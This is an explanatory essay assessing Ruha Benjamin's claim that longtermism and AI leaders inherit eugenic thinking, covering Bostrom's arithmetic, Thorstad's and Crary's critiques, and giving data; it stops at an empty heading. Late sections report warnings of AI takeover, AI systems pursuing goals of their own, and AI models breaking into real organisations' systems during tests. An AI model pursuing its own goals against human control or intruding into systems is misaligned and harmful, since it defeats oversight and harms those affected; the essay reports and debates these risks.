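# Ruha Benjamin on longtermism, technology elites and eugenics

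## Ruha Benjamin's work, and what eugenics and longtermism are

Ruha Benjamin is a sociologist at Princeton University who writes about race, science and technology. Longtermism is a school of moral philosophy that puts great weight on the far future. Eugenics was a programme to breed better human beings that shaped law and medicine in the early twentieth century. Benjamin argues that longtermism and the futures that technology leaders promote both carry on the thinking of eugenics. In both, she thinks, powerful people rank human lives and treat those ranked lower as expendable.

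Benjamin calls this habit of mind the eugenic imagination. In a 2024 interview with Justin Hendrix, *Imagining 2025 and Beyond with Dr. Ruha Benjamin*, she described it as a way of looking at groups that ranks them and "considers some people more disposable than others". She told Hesselbein (2025) that imagination runs along a spectrum, with "deadly eugenic forms" towards one end and forms that serve justice towards the other. In 2024, after a decade of working towards the idea, she applied it to longtermism in her book *Imagination: A Manifesto* and to technology leaders, whom she calls the "artificial intelligentsia", in her essay *The New Artificial Intelligentsia*.

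### From stem cells to "everyday eugenics"

Benjamin's first book, *People's Science* (2013), is about a public research programme that she watched from the inside. In 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which set up a state agency to fund stem cell research. That year they also narrowly rejected a measure that would have required sizable companies to provide health insurance for their employees. The agency took Benjamin, then a doctoral student, into a training cohort made up almost entirely of bioengineers. She told BU Today, in *CAS Prof’s Book Explores Social Impact of Stem Cell Research*, that people there kept asking her to find out why some communities distrusted the research and stayed out of clinical trials, but that nobody wanted her to study why everyone else was so enthusiastic.

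Benjamin objected to who had a say in the research and who carried its risks. The agency's oversight board reserved ten seats for advocates for particular diseases, but by her account the vetting kept out anyone who might slow things down with a disability perspective or a feminist critique of paying women for their eggs. Fertility clinics consider a donor's education and often her race, but stem cell researchers don't, so poor women and women of colour were more likely to supply eggs for research. Nobody had tracked how repeated extraction affected their health. According to Ingram Academic's description of *People's Science*, researchers welcome marginalised people as test subjects, but those people often cannot afford the treatments. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes her as broadly supportive of the science but worried about the politics.

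*Race After Technology* (2019) applied the same concern to software. Benjamin uses "the New Jim Code", also the title of the book's introduction, to mean new technology that reproduces existing inequality but that people promote and accept as more objective than the openly discriminatory systems of the past. The phrase plays on Jim Crow, the name for legal racial segregation in the American South from the 1890s to the 1950s, and on *The New Jim Crow*, Michelle Alexander's book about mass imprisonment.

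The example that comes closest to eugenics is Beauty AI, a 2016 beauty contest run by an organisation called Youth Laboratories and judged by software. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries sent in selfies, and a deep learning system trained on pictures that people had labelled scored them on wrinkles, facial symmetry, skin colour and other traits. Benjamin (2019) recounts in *Engineered Inequity*, the book's first chapter, that 38 of the 44 winners were White and only one finalist had visibly dark skin. The team also hoped to read people's health from their photographs. Benjamin considers this serious because a system that conflates beauty with health marks darker people as unhealthy and unfit. She places such assumptions "at the heart of scientific racism and eugenic ideology".

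The contest's creators had not meant this to happen and expressed dismay, but Benjamin gives little weight to their intentions. The linguist John McWhorter had argued in *Time* magazine that machines cannot be racist because they have neither brains nor intentions. Benjamin answers that scholars of race stopped using intent as the test long ago. An indifferent insurance adjuster can still perpetuate racism by feeding credit scores into a formula. This seems right about discrimination, since the victim's loss does not depend on anyone's motive. The argument is harder to apply to eugenics, which was a doctrine with a stated aim, and someone who rejects that aim will want to know why the label still fits.

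The introduction to *Race After Technology* also contains an early version of her complaint about technological utopias. She draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the dominant idea of "the human" sorts people into full humans, not-quite humans and nonhumans. Enthusiasts who look forward to a world beyond the human body overlook this sorting, and their visions, Benjamin writes, "assume that we have all had a chance to be human".

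In *Viral Justice* (2022), which grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, Benjamin uses the word eugenics very broadly. "Ours is a eugenicist society," she writes, giving the funding of school districts and the triage of patients as examples of what she calls "everyday eugenics". In a 2019 sentence quoted in The Nation's review, *The Ghost in the Machine*, she had already called the Movement for Black Lives "implicitly an anti-eugenics movement", because it aims to sustain Black life in general as well as to stop police killings. Williams (2023), in a review also titled *Viral Justice*, summarizes what she wants instead as a set of social relations that does not need losers.

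In *Viral Justice*, Benjamin writes that people are connected not only to other living things but "to those yet born". She cites the Great Law of Peace of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, an alliance of Indigenous nations in North America, for the idea that decisions have effects across seven generations. She also praises Chile's constitutional convention for asking whether future generations should have rights. Since she supports concern for future people, her later objection to longtermism has to be about who gets to speak for them and what people alive today must give up on their behalf.

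### What eugenics was

Eugenics is the belief, and the policies built on it, that a society should improve its population by favouring the reproduction or survival of people it judges superior. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, from the Greek for "good birth". In *Legacies of Eugenics*, the legal scholar Osagie Obasogie (2024) quotes Galton's aim of helping "the more suitable races or strains of blood" prevail over the rest sooner than they would have unaided. Eugenicists held that intelligence, poverty, criminality and morality passed from parents to children, and that a family's place in society therefore reflected its biology.

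Eugenic ideas led to two kinds of policy. Positive eugenics encourages births among people the authorities regard as good stock, while negative eugenics prevents births among those they regard as unfit. In the early twentieth century, American public health officials practised positive eugenics by holding "Better Baby" contests to encourage White families to have children, and by giving maternal and child health support to favoured groups while withholding it from minority communities. The main instrument of negative eugenics in the United States was compulsory sterilisation. Indiana passed the world's first eugenics law in 1907, requiring the involuntary sterilisation of certain people in state custody. By Obasogie's count, 32 states passed compulsory sterilisation laws.

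The Supreme Court upheld these laws in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), a case about Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old whom Virginia had classed as "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that society could prevent the "manifestly unfit" from having children, and added, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Historians usually estimate that American states sterilised between 60,000 and 70,000 people under such laws over the twentieth century, about 20,000 of them in California.

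Eugenic beliefs were central to ordinary American science and medicine, as the Center for Genetics and Society stresses in *Challenging the Legacies of Eugenics in Science, Medicine, and Technology* (2024). Officials in Nazi Germany studied American law closely, and American eugenicists were proud of the attention. Benjamin adds that many early American supporters were progressives who thought of eugenics as social uplift. This is one reason she gives little credit to good intentions in the technology industry.

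Three features of this history do separate work in later arguments, and it helps to pull them apart:

- **Ranking.** Eugenicists believed that some people, and some groups, were worth more than others.
- **Measurement.** They claimed to be able to read that worth off a person, through pedigrees, physical examinations and, from the 1910s, intelligence tests.
- **State coercion.** Governments acted on the results, by sterilising people or by locking them up during their childbearing years.

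Carrie Buck's case involved all three. Better Baby contests involved ranking and measurement, but nobody forced mothers to enter. Beauty AI also ranked and measured people, but no government was involved and it had no effect on who had children. With unequal school funding, the state is involved, but the ranking has to be inferred from who ends up with less. Benjamin's eugenic imagination requires only the ranking and a readiness to treat the people at the bottom as disposable, which makes it much broader than eugenics in the historian's sense. A broad definition is legitimate, but readers who associate "eugenic" with *Buck v. Bell* will think she is claiming more than hers requires.

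### Longtermism and its neighbours

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill defends this moderate form of the view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that future people count morally, that there could be a great many of them, and that people alive today can affect how their lives go. Since a key priority need not be the only one, someone can accept this view and still think that ending poverty matters just as much.

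In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define strong longtermism as a claim about the most important decisions people face today. In those decisions, they argue, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does most of its good there. By the far future they mean roughly everything more than a century away.

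The argument rests on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose that 100 trillion people (10¹⁴) will live in the future if humanity survives. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion (10⁻⁹) then saves, in expectation, 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁹ = 100,000 lives. Few charities could match that on an ordinary budget. Two well-known weaknesses of the calculation are that it depends on a tiny probability nobody can check, and that it counts the non-existence of future people as a loss, which many philosophers deny because nobody is there to suffer it. Longtermists tend to find the comparison with eugenics baffling because the calculation gives every life the same weight, whatever the person's race, wealth or ability. Benjamin's side can object that a large enough number of possible people can outweigh everyone now alive.

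Critics often conflate longtermism with three other things that do overlap with it. One is effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. MacAskill helped found it, and much of longtermism's money and talent came through it. But effective altruists need not be longtermists, and a large share of the movement's giving has gone to causes such as malaria nets and cash for poor households, which bring benefits within a few years.

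An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Longtermists care about these risks because of the generations that would never exist, but people who don't think about the far future also have strong reason to worry about a pandemic that could kill everyone next year. The part of the definition about lost potential is more contentious than the part about extinction, because someone has to decide what humanity's potential is.

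Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. Some writers combine it with longtermism, most famously the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also did most to establish the study of existential risk. For someone who holds both views, a future without enhanced or digital minds might count as a great failure. But plenty of transhumanists mainly want to live longer themselves, and a longtermist can hope that the people of the far future will be much like us. Of these views, transhumanism is closest to eugenics in subject matter, because it too is about improving human beings. Most of its present-day defenders would leave the choice to individuals, whereas the American sterilisation laws took it away.

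### What "heir to eugenics" can mean

Calling longtermism an heir to eugenics could mean any of three claims. Benjamin does not separate them, and her argument often draws on more than one at once. They are worth separating because each depends on different evidence.

One claim is that longtermists, or technology leaders, repeat the eugenicist's ranking of lives in new terms, with future or digital people at the top and today's poor or disabled people at the bottom. This could be true even if no longtermist had ever heard of Galton. Testing it means reading what both groups have written and working out what their principles imply.

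Another is about measuring intelligence. Eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity that a test could measure and that determined a person's worth. If people who build or fund AI think this way about humans or machines, they share a practice with the eugenicists. A critic has to show more than an interest in test scores, because the objectionable step is judging what someone's life is worth from a score.

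The last claim is about descent through people and institutions. For example, Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. This claim is the easiest of the three to prove, because archives can settle it, but it is the least informative about what anyone believes now. For comparison, Obasogie found that Robert Edwards, who won a Nobel Prize for developing in vitro fertilisation (IVF), had served three times as a trustee of the same society, as late as the mid-1990s. He also found that Edwards had seen IVF partly as a tool for shifting the traits of a whole population. Obasogie is scathing about Edwards, but still writes that nothing in the basic aim of IVF, overcoming infertility, is intrinsically eugenic.

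## The argument against longtermism in Imagination: A Manifesto

*Imagination: A Manifesto* (2024) is a short book for general readers about how societies picture the future and who gets to picture it. Benjamin discusses longtermism in the first chapter, "Whose Imagination?", and eugenics in the third, "Imagining Eugenics". Together, the chapters amount to a charge that longtermists rank the lives of people who don't exist yet above those of people who are suffering today.

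### From imagination to "new-ish" stories

Benjamin starts by claiming that imagination does harm as well as good. She told Hendrix that people usually associate the word with play and creativity, but she wants to leave room for "the good, the bad, and the ugly". She counts mass incarceration, digital surveillance and eugenics among the deadly systems that somebody first had to imagine.

In the chapter on eugenics, Benjamin finds the eugenic imagination in many places. Some of her examples are eugenic in the ordinary sense, such as forced sterilisation in women's prisons, but many are not. According to a reader's detailed notes, *Imagination by Benjamin, Part 2* (2024), she calls prisons themselves eugenic institutions, and she includes understaffed daycare centres and police who harass Black children at play. She ends with a park bench whose spikes retract only when the sitter pays. *My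 review of Imagination* (2025) adds her example of video games whose makers never advocate eliminating anyone but still build worlds in which some people are worth more than others. Nobody in these later cases needs a theory of heredity, since the ranking of people is built into the design of a bench or a budget.

Benjamin also argues that those who "monopolize resources monopolize imagination". One of her examples is the summer of 1969, when the Moon landing dominated the airwaves while tens of thousands of people attended the Harlem Cultural Festival in New York. *Imagination by Benjamin, Part 1* (2024) records her quoting a festival-goer who thought the money spent on the landing could have fed poor Black people in Harlem. In a talk covered by Word In Black's *Can You Imagine Life Without White Supremacy* (2023), she made the same complaint about today's technology futurists, who she said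 invest in space travel, superintelligent AI and bunkers "while casting health care and housing for all as outlandish and unimaginable".

Benjamin uses longtermism as an example of a "new-ish" story, one that looks new but repeats an old harm. She borrows from the writer Thomas Berry the idea that we are between old stories, which justified colonialism and white supremacy, and new ones, which would be about solidarity. In an interview for Barnes & Noble's podcast *Poured Over*, she said that obvious villains are easy to spot, and that the harder skill is noticing harm that comes with a "do good ethos" and a veneer of technological progress. She gave the example of generative AI, which relies on poorly treated workers in places such as the Philippines.

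Benjamin argues that longtermists think our most important task is to secure the potential of "imaginary future people". Some of the most outspoken look forward to digital descendants with the same moral standing as you and me. In her account, they treat ending poverty, addressing climate change and preventing catastrophic wars as "feel-good projects". She also objects to who is doing the planning. *Reading Group Week 1* (Reading Group or something, 2025) quotes her complaint that those shaping the "future of humanity" come from "a very small sliver of humanity". "Future of humanity" is a dig at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford.

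Benjamin argues that a story is new, rather than new-ish, only if it makes a serious effort to relieve injustice and suffering that exist now. She writes that the real choice is "between solidarity and indifference" towards flesh-and-blood people, not between effective and ineffective altruism.

The test is so strict that a scientist who spent the 1960s working only on climate change would probably have failed it, even though many of the people she was trying to protect are alive now. Benjamin calls it "one way to tell", so she may not mean it to settle every case. But if a project can be worthwhile without relieving present suffering, failing the test isn't enough to condemn longtermism.

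### "Feel-good projects" and Bostrom's arithmetic

The phrase "feel-good projects" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, dated 2012 on his website and published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013. He writes that altruism is too scarce for us to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". He doesn't say which projects he means; Benjamin supplies the list of poverty, climate change and war. Whether that list is fair depends largely on a calculation Bostrom sets out just before this passage.

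- Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.
- Suppose that some action lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸.
- The action then saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation. That is 100 million, or a hundred times a million.

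This conservative version leaves out space colonies and minds that run on computers. Including both, Bostrom estimates at least 10⁵² future lives. He calculates that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he states.) He writes that one might therefore argue that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain.

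So Benjamin is right that, on these numbers, ending poverty matters less than reducing existential risk, at least if we count only the direct benefits of ending it. But Bostrom calls "maxipok", his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb at best, because he thinks there are clearly other moral ends.

The result depends on four moral premises: lives usually have positive value; their value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one; it doesn't matter when a person lives; and it doesn't matter whether the person already exists or will exist only if we act in a certain way. The last premise affects the result most. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today counted, cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ would save 80 lives in expectation instead of 100 million. The result also depends on treating a tiny chance of saving an enormous number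 of people as being as good as saving a smaller number for certain.

Bostrom's figure also depends on a factual premise that is easier to miss. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) grants the moral premises for the sake of argument and still finds the figure misleading, because the reduction in risk it describes sounds tiny but is huge. Extinction is a risk in every century, and the figure assumes that humanity survives ten million centuries. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of that, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%.

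If the risk instead stays at one in five per century and we can affect only this century's risk, surviving this century secures about five centuries of human life on average, including this one. With Bostrom's population figure, that is 5 billion lives, so cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 50 lives.

Longtermists can answer that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis. He cites Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism with MacAskill and wrote *The Precipice* (2020). If the hypothesis is true, it restores most of the astronomical value. But the case for prioritizing extinction prevention over helping today's poor then depends on a forecast about the safety of millions of future centuries, which nobody is well placed to make.

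Thorstad reworks a published cost-effectiveness estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. One model in that estimate put the cost at $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. Assuming a 20% risk of extinction per century raises the cost to between $12,500 and $625,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. Someone who gives future people full weight might therefore still have good reason to fund malaria nets first.

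### Do longtermists rank living people?

Longtermists' basic calculation gives every life the same weight, so it doesn't rank people. Future people outweigh people alive today in it because there are far more of them. A health ministry reasons similarly when it vaccinates a million children before paying for one very expensive operation, and few of us would call that eugenic. Benjamin might, since she has described the triage of patients as everyday eugenics. But if the word covers every hard choice about scarce money, calling longtermism eugenic doesn't explain what is wrong with it in particular.

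Bostrom's argument can still lead to ranking lives, because he holds their quality and length constant, and once these vary, longer and better lives count for more. He suggests that disease, poverty, injustice and "various biological limitations" often mar lives today, and that future lives could be much better. A disability activist would want to know who decides what counts as a limitation.

Another argument depends on people's usefulness. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), cites a 2013 doctoral thesis in which the longtermist Nick Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries is substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor countries, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and economically productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically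 more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary replies that he hasn't disavowed the reasoning.

Beckstead's argument is the best evidence for Benjamin's charge because it ranks living people by what they can contribute. Its only premises are the priority of the far future and a debatable claim about economics. Unlike the eugenicists, Beckstead denies that people differ in intrinsic worth, but that would make little difference to the people such a policy passed over.

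The movement hasn't distributed its money the way his argument implies it should. Lucas Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that effective giving organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025. Roughly half went to global health and about 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes dangerous AI and engineered pandemics. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, moved about $490 million, all of it for global health. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* includes 25 grants, worth $53 million, for urgent needs created by foreign aid cuts.

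The balance is shifting, though. By Moore's rough figures, catastrophic risks received about 20% of $1.2 billion in 2024, so spending on them more than doubled in a year. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, already gives about half of its money to catastrophic risks and some 35% to global health. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. The letter also credits the funder's global health grants with saving over 100,000 lives.

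"Indifference" is the wrong word for a movement that spends its money this way. Longtermists can't take all the credit, because many effective altruists fund health programmes without accepting longtermism. Not all spending on catastrophic risk is meant for the far future, either. Benjamin's complaint fits strong longtermists who would move the whole budget to the far future, and it will fit the movement better if the recent trend continues.

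### Digital descendants, war and climate

Giving digital minds moral standing doesn't imply replacing human beings with them. People who think animals matter morally don't want animals to replace us. Bostrom even considers it an existential catastrophe if unconscious machines replace biological intelligence, because nobody would be there to enjoy the future.

Benjamin still has a point. Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originates on Earth, and he sees no reason to limit what we value to the species *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants changed so much that they became a different species, that "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", but permanently preventing such a change might be one. He also estimates that the reachable universe has room for at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of life on computers. Anyone who simply adds up good lives therefore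 has a reason to prefer the computers, by a factor of 10²⁰. This calculation doesn't require violence against living people, but it also gives flesh-and-blood humans no special claim to the future, so longtermists who want to keep such a claim have to justify it on other grounds.

Benjamin's list is mistaken about catastrophic war. Bostrom names war between major powers as one of the processes that could degrade humanity's long-term potential, and Thorstad gives reducing the threat of nuclear conflict as a standard example of longtermist work. She would have a stronger case about wars that humanity is sure to survive. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the final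 1% would also end the rest of human history. Bostrom also observes that the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on a graph of world population. He means to convey how much worse extinction would be, but critics understandably find the comparison chilling.

Climate change is a better example for her argument. Crary cites Ord's view that thirteen degrees of warming would be an unprecedented global calamity but not an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill's "best guess" that some people would survive fifteen. Ord and MacAskill both rank AI and engineered pathogens as more pressing. MacAskill does call the damage that warming may do to poor tropical farming countries a "colossal injustice", and he writes that solving the problem requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because he then recommends donating to effective non-profits.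 That seems harsh, since some of those non-profits could campaign against Shell. Still, longtermists do rank climate change lower because they expect humanity to survive it, and many of the people it kills will be poor.

### Crary's objection to counting

Crary objects to the counting behind longtermists' main defence, which is that they count everyone equally. She argues that to add up wellbeing across continents and centuries, effective altruists and longtermists must assume they can measure it from a detached position, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". In her view, nobody can recognise systematic injustice from that position, because understanding violence against an oppressed group requires knowing the history of the institutions that keep producing it, and those institutions often work by hiding that history. She also holds that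 just and unjust relationships are part of what makes an action right or wrong, so a calculation that leaves them out rests on a false picture of morality. Crary therefore thinks we should drop the question of whether extra happy people make the world better.

If Crary is right, weighing everyone equally doesn't clear longtermists of Benjamin's charge. The harms of climate change fall mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups, whose vulnerability comes from long histories of injustice. Crary calls it "theory-induced callousness" to treat those harms as less urgent because they won't end humanity, and she thinks this justifies talk of a racist strain in longtermism. She adds to Benjamin's account of whom the longtermist imagination leaves out by explaining how people who sincerely believe in equality could leave them out without noticing.

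Some effective altruists reply that they could in principle study injustice and evaluate social movements, using the methods of sociology if necessary. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, would keep the calculations but drop the fixation on extinction. He argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything to improve the future, and is good to do regardless. Crary rejects both replies because they still start from the detached point of view.

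Benjamin's argument is a good reason not to rely on counting lives alone, but she goes too far here, because it is a poor reason to give up counting. Someone who knows exactly how a district came to have no clinics may still need to know how many children a malaria programme would save there. A pandemic that killed everyone would also kill the groups that most concern her, and wanting to prevent it requires no particular theory of population ethics.

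### What Benjamin thinks we owe the future

Benjamin still gives weight to people not yet born, as she did in *Viral Justice*. She told Hendrix that the bees she had watched filling her hives over the summer die before winter, and that they make honey for the bees that come after them. She takes this as a lesson in "intergenerational solidarity", and again cites the seven generations of Indigenous tradition. At 25 to 30 years each, seven generations span about two centuries, well beyond the hundred years after which Greaves and MacAskill's far future begins.

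A longtermist could tell the story of the bees almost unchanged. Bostrom gives several reasons for reducing existential risk that don't depend on his arithmetic, including a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us and not to be "the failing link in the chain of generations". MacAskill, in a passage that Crary calls farcical, presents longtermism as an extension of the civil rights and women's suffrage movements, which sought recognition for people without power. Crary objects that such movements were already fighting for future generations. Benjamin can't dismiss future people as imaginary, because the seventh generation doesn't exist yet either.

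Benjamin wants whoever comes after us to live well but, unlike longtermists, gives no sign of thinking that the world is better if more people come. Without that premise, there is no total of 10¹⁶ potential lives to weigh against a famine. Most of her disagreement with Bostrom comes from this, although she doesn't argue against the premise directly.

Bostrom and Benjamin also disagree about sacrifice. Bostrom's calculation is a method for deciding what to give up. Benjamin rejects the zero-sum idea of "winner takes all", and told Hendrix that for one person to do well, others have to do well too. Applied across time, this means that relieving injustice now is part of providing for descendants. This is often true, since a child who gets enough to eat will probably raise healthier children. But the two aims can compete. Money spent on a vaccine against a disease that may never appear can't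 also feed hungry children this year, and people who feel solidarity with both groups still need a way to decide how to divide it.

Benjamin differs most clearly from longtermists over who decides. In the book's fourth chapter, excerpted in Thought Soup's *Reading Group Week 2* (2025), she asks what it would take to "redistribute the future", and her first step is to reckon with those who now monopolise the space to envision it. She doesn't think formal consultation is enough. She told Hendrix that Sidewalk Labs, a Google-linked company, invited Indigenous residents to advise on a high-tech district it planned in Toronto, then published a report that ignored their recommendations. Bostrom finds it plausible that most of the world's people would support reducing existential risk if they deliberated about it. On Benjamin's view, someone has to ask them and be willing to change the plan in response.

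## The New Artificial Intelligentsia and the lectures of 2025 and 2026

The Los Angeles Review of Books published Benjamin's essay *The New Artificial Intelligentsia* in October 2024 as the fifth in Legacies of Eugenics, a series that Obasogie organised. The essay opens with an exchange from the autumn of 2016, when Benjamin gave a talk titled "Are Robots Racist?" at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. A mathematician in the audience politely agreed that biased algorithms were an important problem, then assured her that AI would eventually show us how to solve it.

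Benjamin had already written at length about what AI does to people. In the essay she turns to the people who make it, and to "the eugenic values and logics" she thinks they build into it. She complains that many of those behind automated triage, "smart" weapons and face recognition that leads to false arrests also present themselves as humanity's saviours. She cites Lavender and the Gospel, systems that the Israeli military has used to choose targets in Gaza, and asks why such deadly inventions have such saccharine names.

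She developed the essay into two Tanner Lectures on human values at Harvard on 9 and 10 April 2025. She reused much of this material in the Parker Lecture, on ethics in telecommunications, in Washington on 10 September 2026, and in a talk at the Singapore Writers Festival on 22 November. In both, she added a list of beliefs to "unlearn", such as the belief that innovation is the same as social progress.

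### Hype and doom

Benjamin argues that excitement about AI and fear of it serve the same people. The Nerd Reich's *‘We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures’* quotes the Harvard version, in which she says "AI evangelists" try to persuade the public that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, is "possible, imminent, dangerous". Their aim, she argues, is to make us feel obliged to "entrust our fate to them". In the essay she adds that AI safety principles and teams are multiplying "in part to hoard power and resources".

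The mechanism is plausible. Hype attracts investors, and a warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. A frightened government will look for experts, and many of them work for the companies it wants to regulate.

In her lectures, Benjamin assigns the roles a little differently. Hesselbein, who interviewed her after her June 2025 keynote in Milan, summarised the keynote as a contrast between a "doomer" story from Hollywood and a "boomer" story from Silicon Valley. In Singapore, her examples of the doomer story were *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, according to *American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI* (Ong, 2026). She said that both stories assume that "technology is in the driver’s seat", and that it suits the companies if we believe we have no power to question it. She also told Hesselbein that ordinary harms, such as homelessness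 and having to pay for health care, can be overlooked when everyone is arguing about AI.

AI companies have a financial stake in these stories, since their share prices depend on investors believing that much more capable systems are coming. But the warnings began before there was much to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, hoping to bring about a runaway acceleration of technology. As Arc recounts, he then decided that a superintelligence without human values would by default kill everyone. He had an institute to fund but no chatbot to sell when he began warning people about this, and he has continued ever since.

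More recent warnings come from people who helped create the technology. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his explanation that AI systems would be pursuing goals of their own, and that you or I would have as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano also wants the AI labs to stop some of their work on algorithms "right now". The host, Geoffrey Hinton, won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports him saying that superintelligence is closer than he had expected and that we don't know how to keep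 it under control.

Both men have ties to AI companies. Christiano once worked at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the foundation that controls it (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). Hinton was an early investor in Cohere. But what they ask for reveals more than these ties do. If Benjamin is right, a warning should end with a request to trust the people building AI. Christiano's ends with a demand that they stop some of that work, which would cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company even though he expected to lose his shares.

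Benjamin's theory fits a company that warns about AI and keeps building it. In September 2026 The Guardian reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had warned of existential risks to humanity in its stock market documents. Companies have legal reasons to list risks there, and this warning might have scared buyers away. But it's fair to ask why anyone who believes it should be building the technology. Anthropic's usual answer is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so safety-minded developers had better lead the work. That answer is close to the request for trust that Benjamin describes.

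A warning can serve someone's interest and still be true, as when a firm that sells smoke alarms warns about fires. A motive is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources, and on "possible" and "imminent" that evidence has moved against Benjamin since 2024. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. As for "dangerous", AI models have broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. None of this establishes that a takeover is likely within three years. Christiano's figure of about 10% for next year is his own judgement, and it could be badly wrong even if he is sincere.

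According to UCC Media Justice Ministry's *Unlearn, imagine, build anew* (2026), Benjamin mainly argued at the Parker Lecture that people and companies, rather than the technology, are responsible for AI's harms. AI safety researchers can accept this, because a company can be responsible for a system it fails to control, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite even if she was trying to hold the dog back. If a company can't reliably control what it builds, we have more reason to regulate it and to avoid entrusting our fate to it. Benjamin's worry about attention still stands, though, because a legislature that spends a year on superintelligence may never get round to false arrests.

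### Intelligence as a number

Benjamin's second claim is about how AI's makers think of the mind. In her abstract in Mahindra Humanities Center's *The Tanner Lectures with Ruha Benjamin* (2025), she says they are dragging us into an "archaic future" where intelligence is "quantified, fixed, and ranked".

Eugenicists did all of these things. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton counted the eminent relatives of judges, statesmen and scientists, and concluded that ability was inherited. He gave little weight to the advantages of growing up in an eminent family. His protégé Karl Pearson, who gave the correlation coefficient its modern form, became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London in 1911.

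Pearson had by then asked teachers to rate thousands of schoolchildren, many of them siblings. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, siblings' mental traits correlated at about 0.5, much the same as their physical traits. Pearson concluded that children inherit ability just as they inherit height, and that education could do little to create it. But siblings usually grow up in the same home, so he couldn't use this figure to separate heredity from upbringing.

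Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised an intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and Binet objected to treating a score as a permanent limit. American eugenicists, including the psychologists Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman, adopted the test as a measure of inborn intelligence. Examiners in Virginia used Terman's version on Carrie Buck and gave her a mental age of nine, which helped the state justify sterilising her.

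AI companies quantify and rank intelligence by publishing their models' test scores and comparing them with their rivals'. Some of the field's ideas come from research on IQ. Microsoft researchers who argued in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics, who were defending mainstream IQ research during the row over *The Bell Curve*. That book suggested that genes might partly explain differences in average scores between racial groups. The definition is about reasoning, planning and learning, and someone can use it without believing anything about race.

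"Fixed" poorly describes how AI companies think about machines, because their business is raising the scores. Buck's score also affected whether she could have children, while a model's rank affects its sales. The parallel with eugenics is much closer when someone concludes that more intelligent beings matter more. The young Yudkowsky came close to this view in 1998, when he wrote that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", and that if it came down to us or them, he was with them. He has since changed his mind. To support her claim, Benjamin needs more examples like Yudkowsky's statement and fewer about test scores.

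### The A-level algorithm

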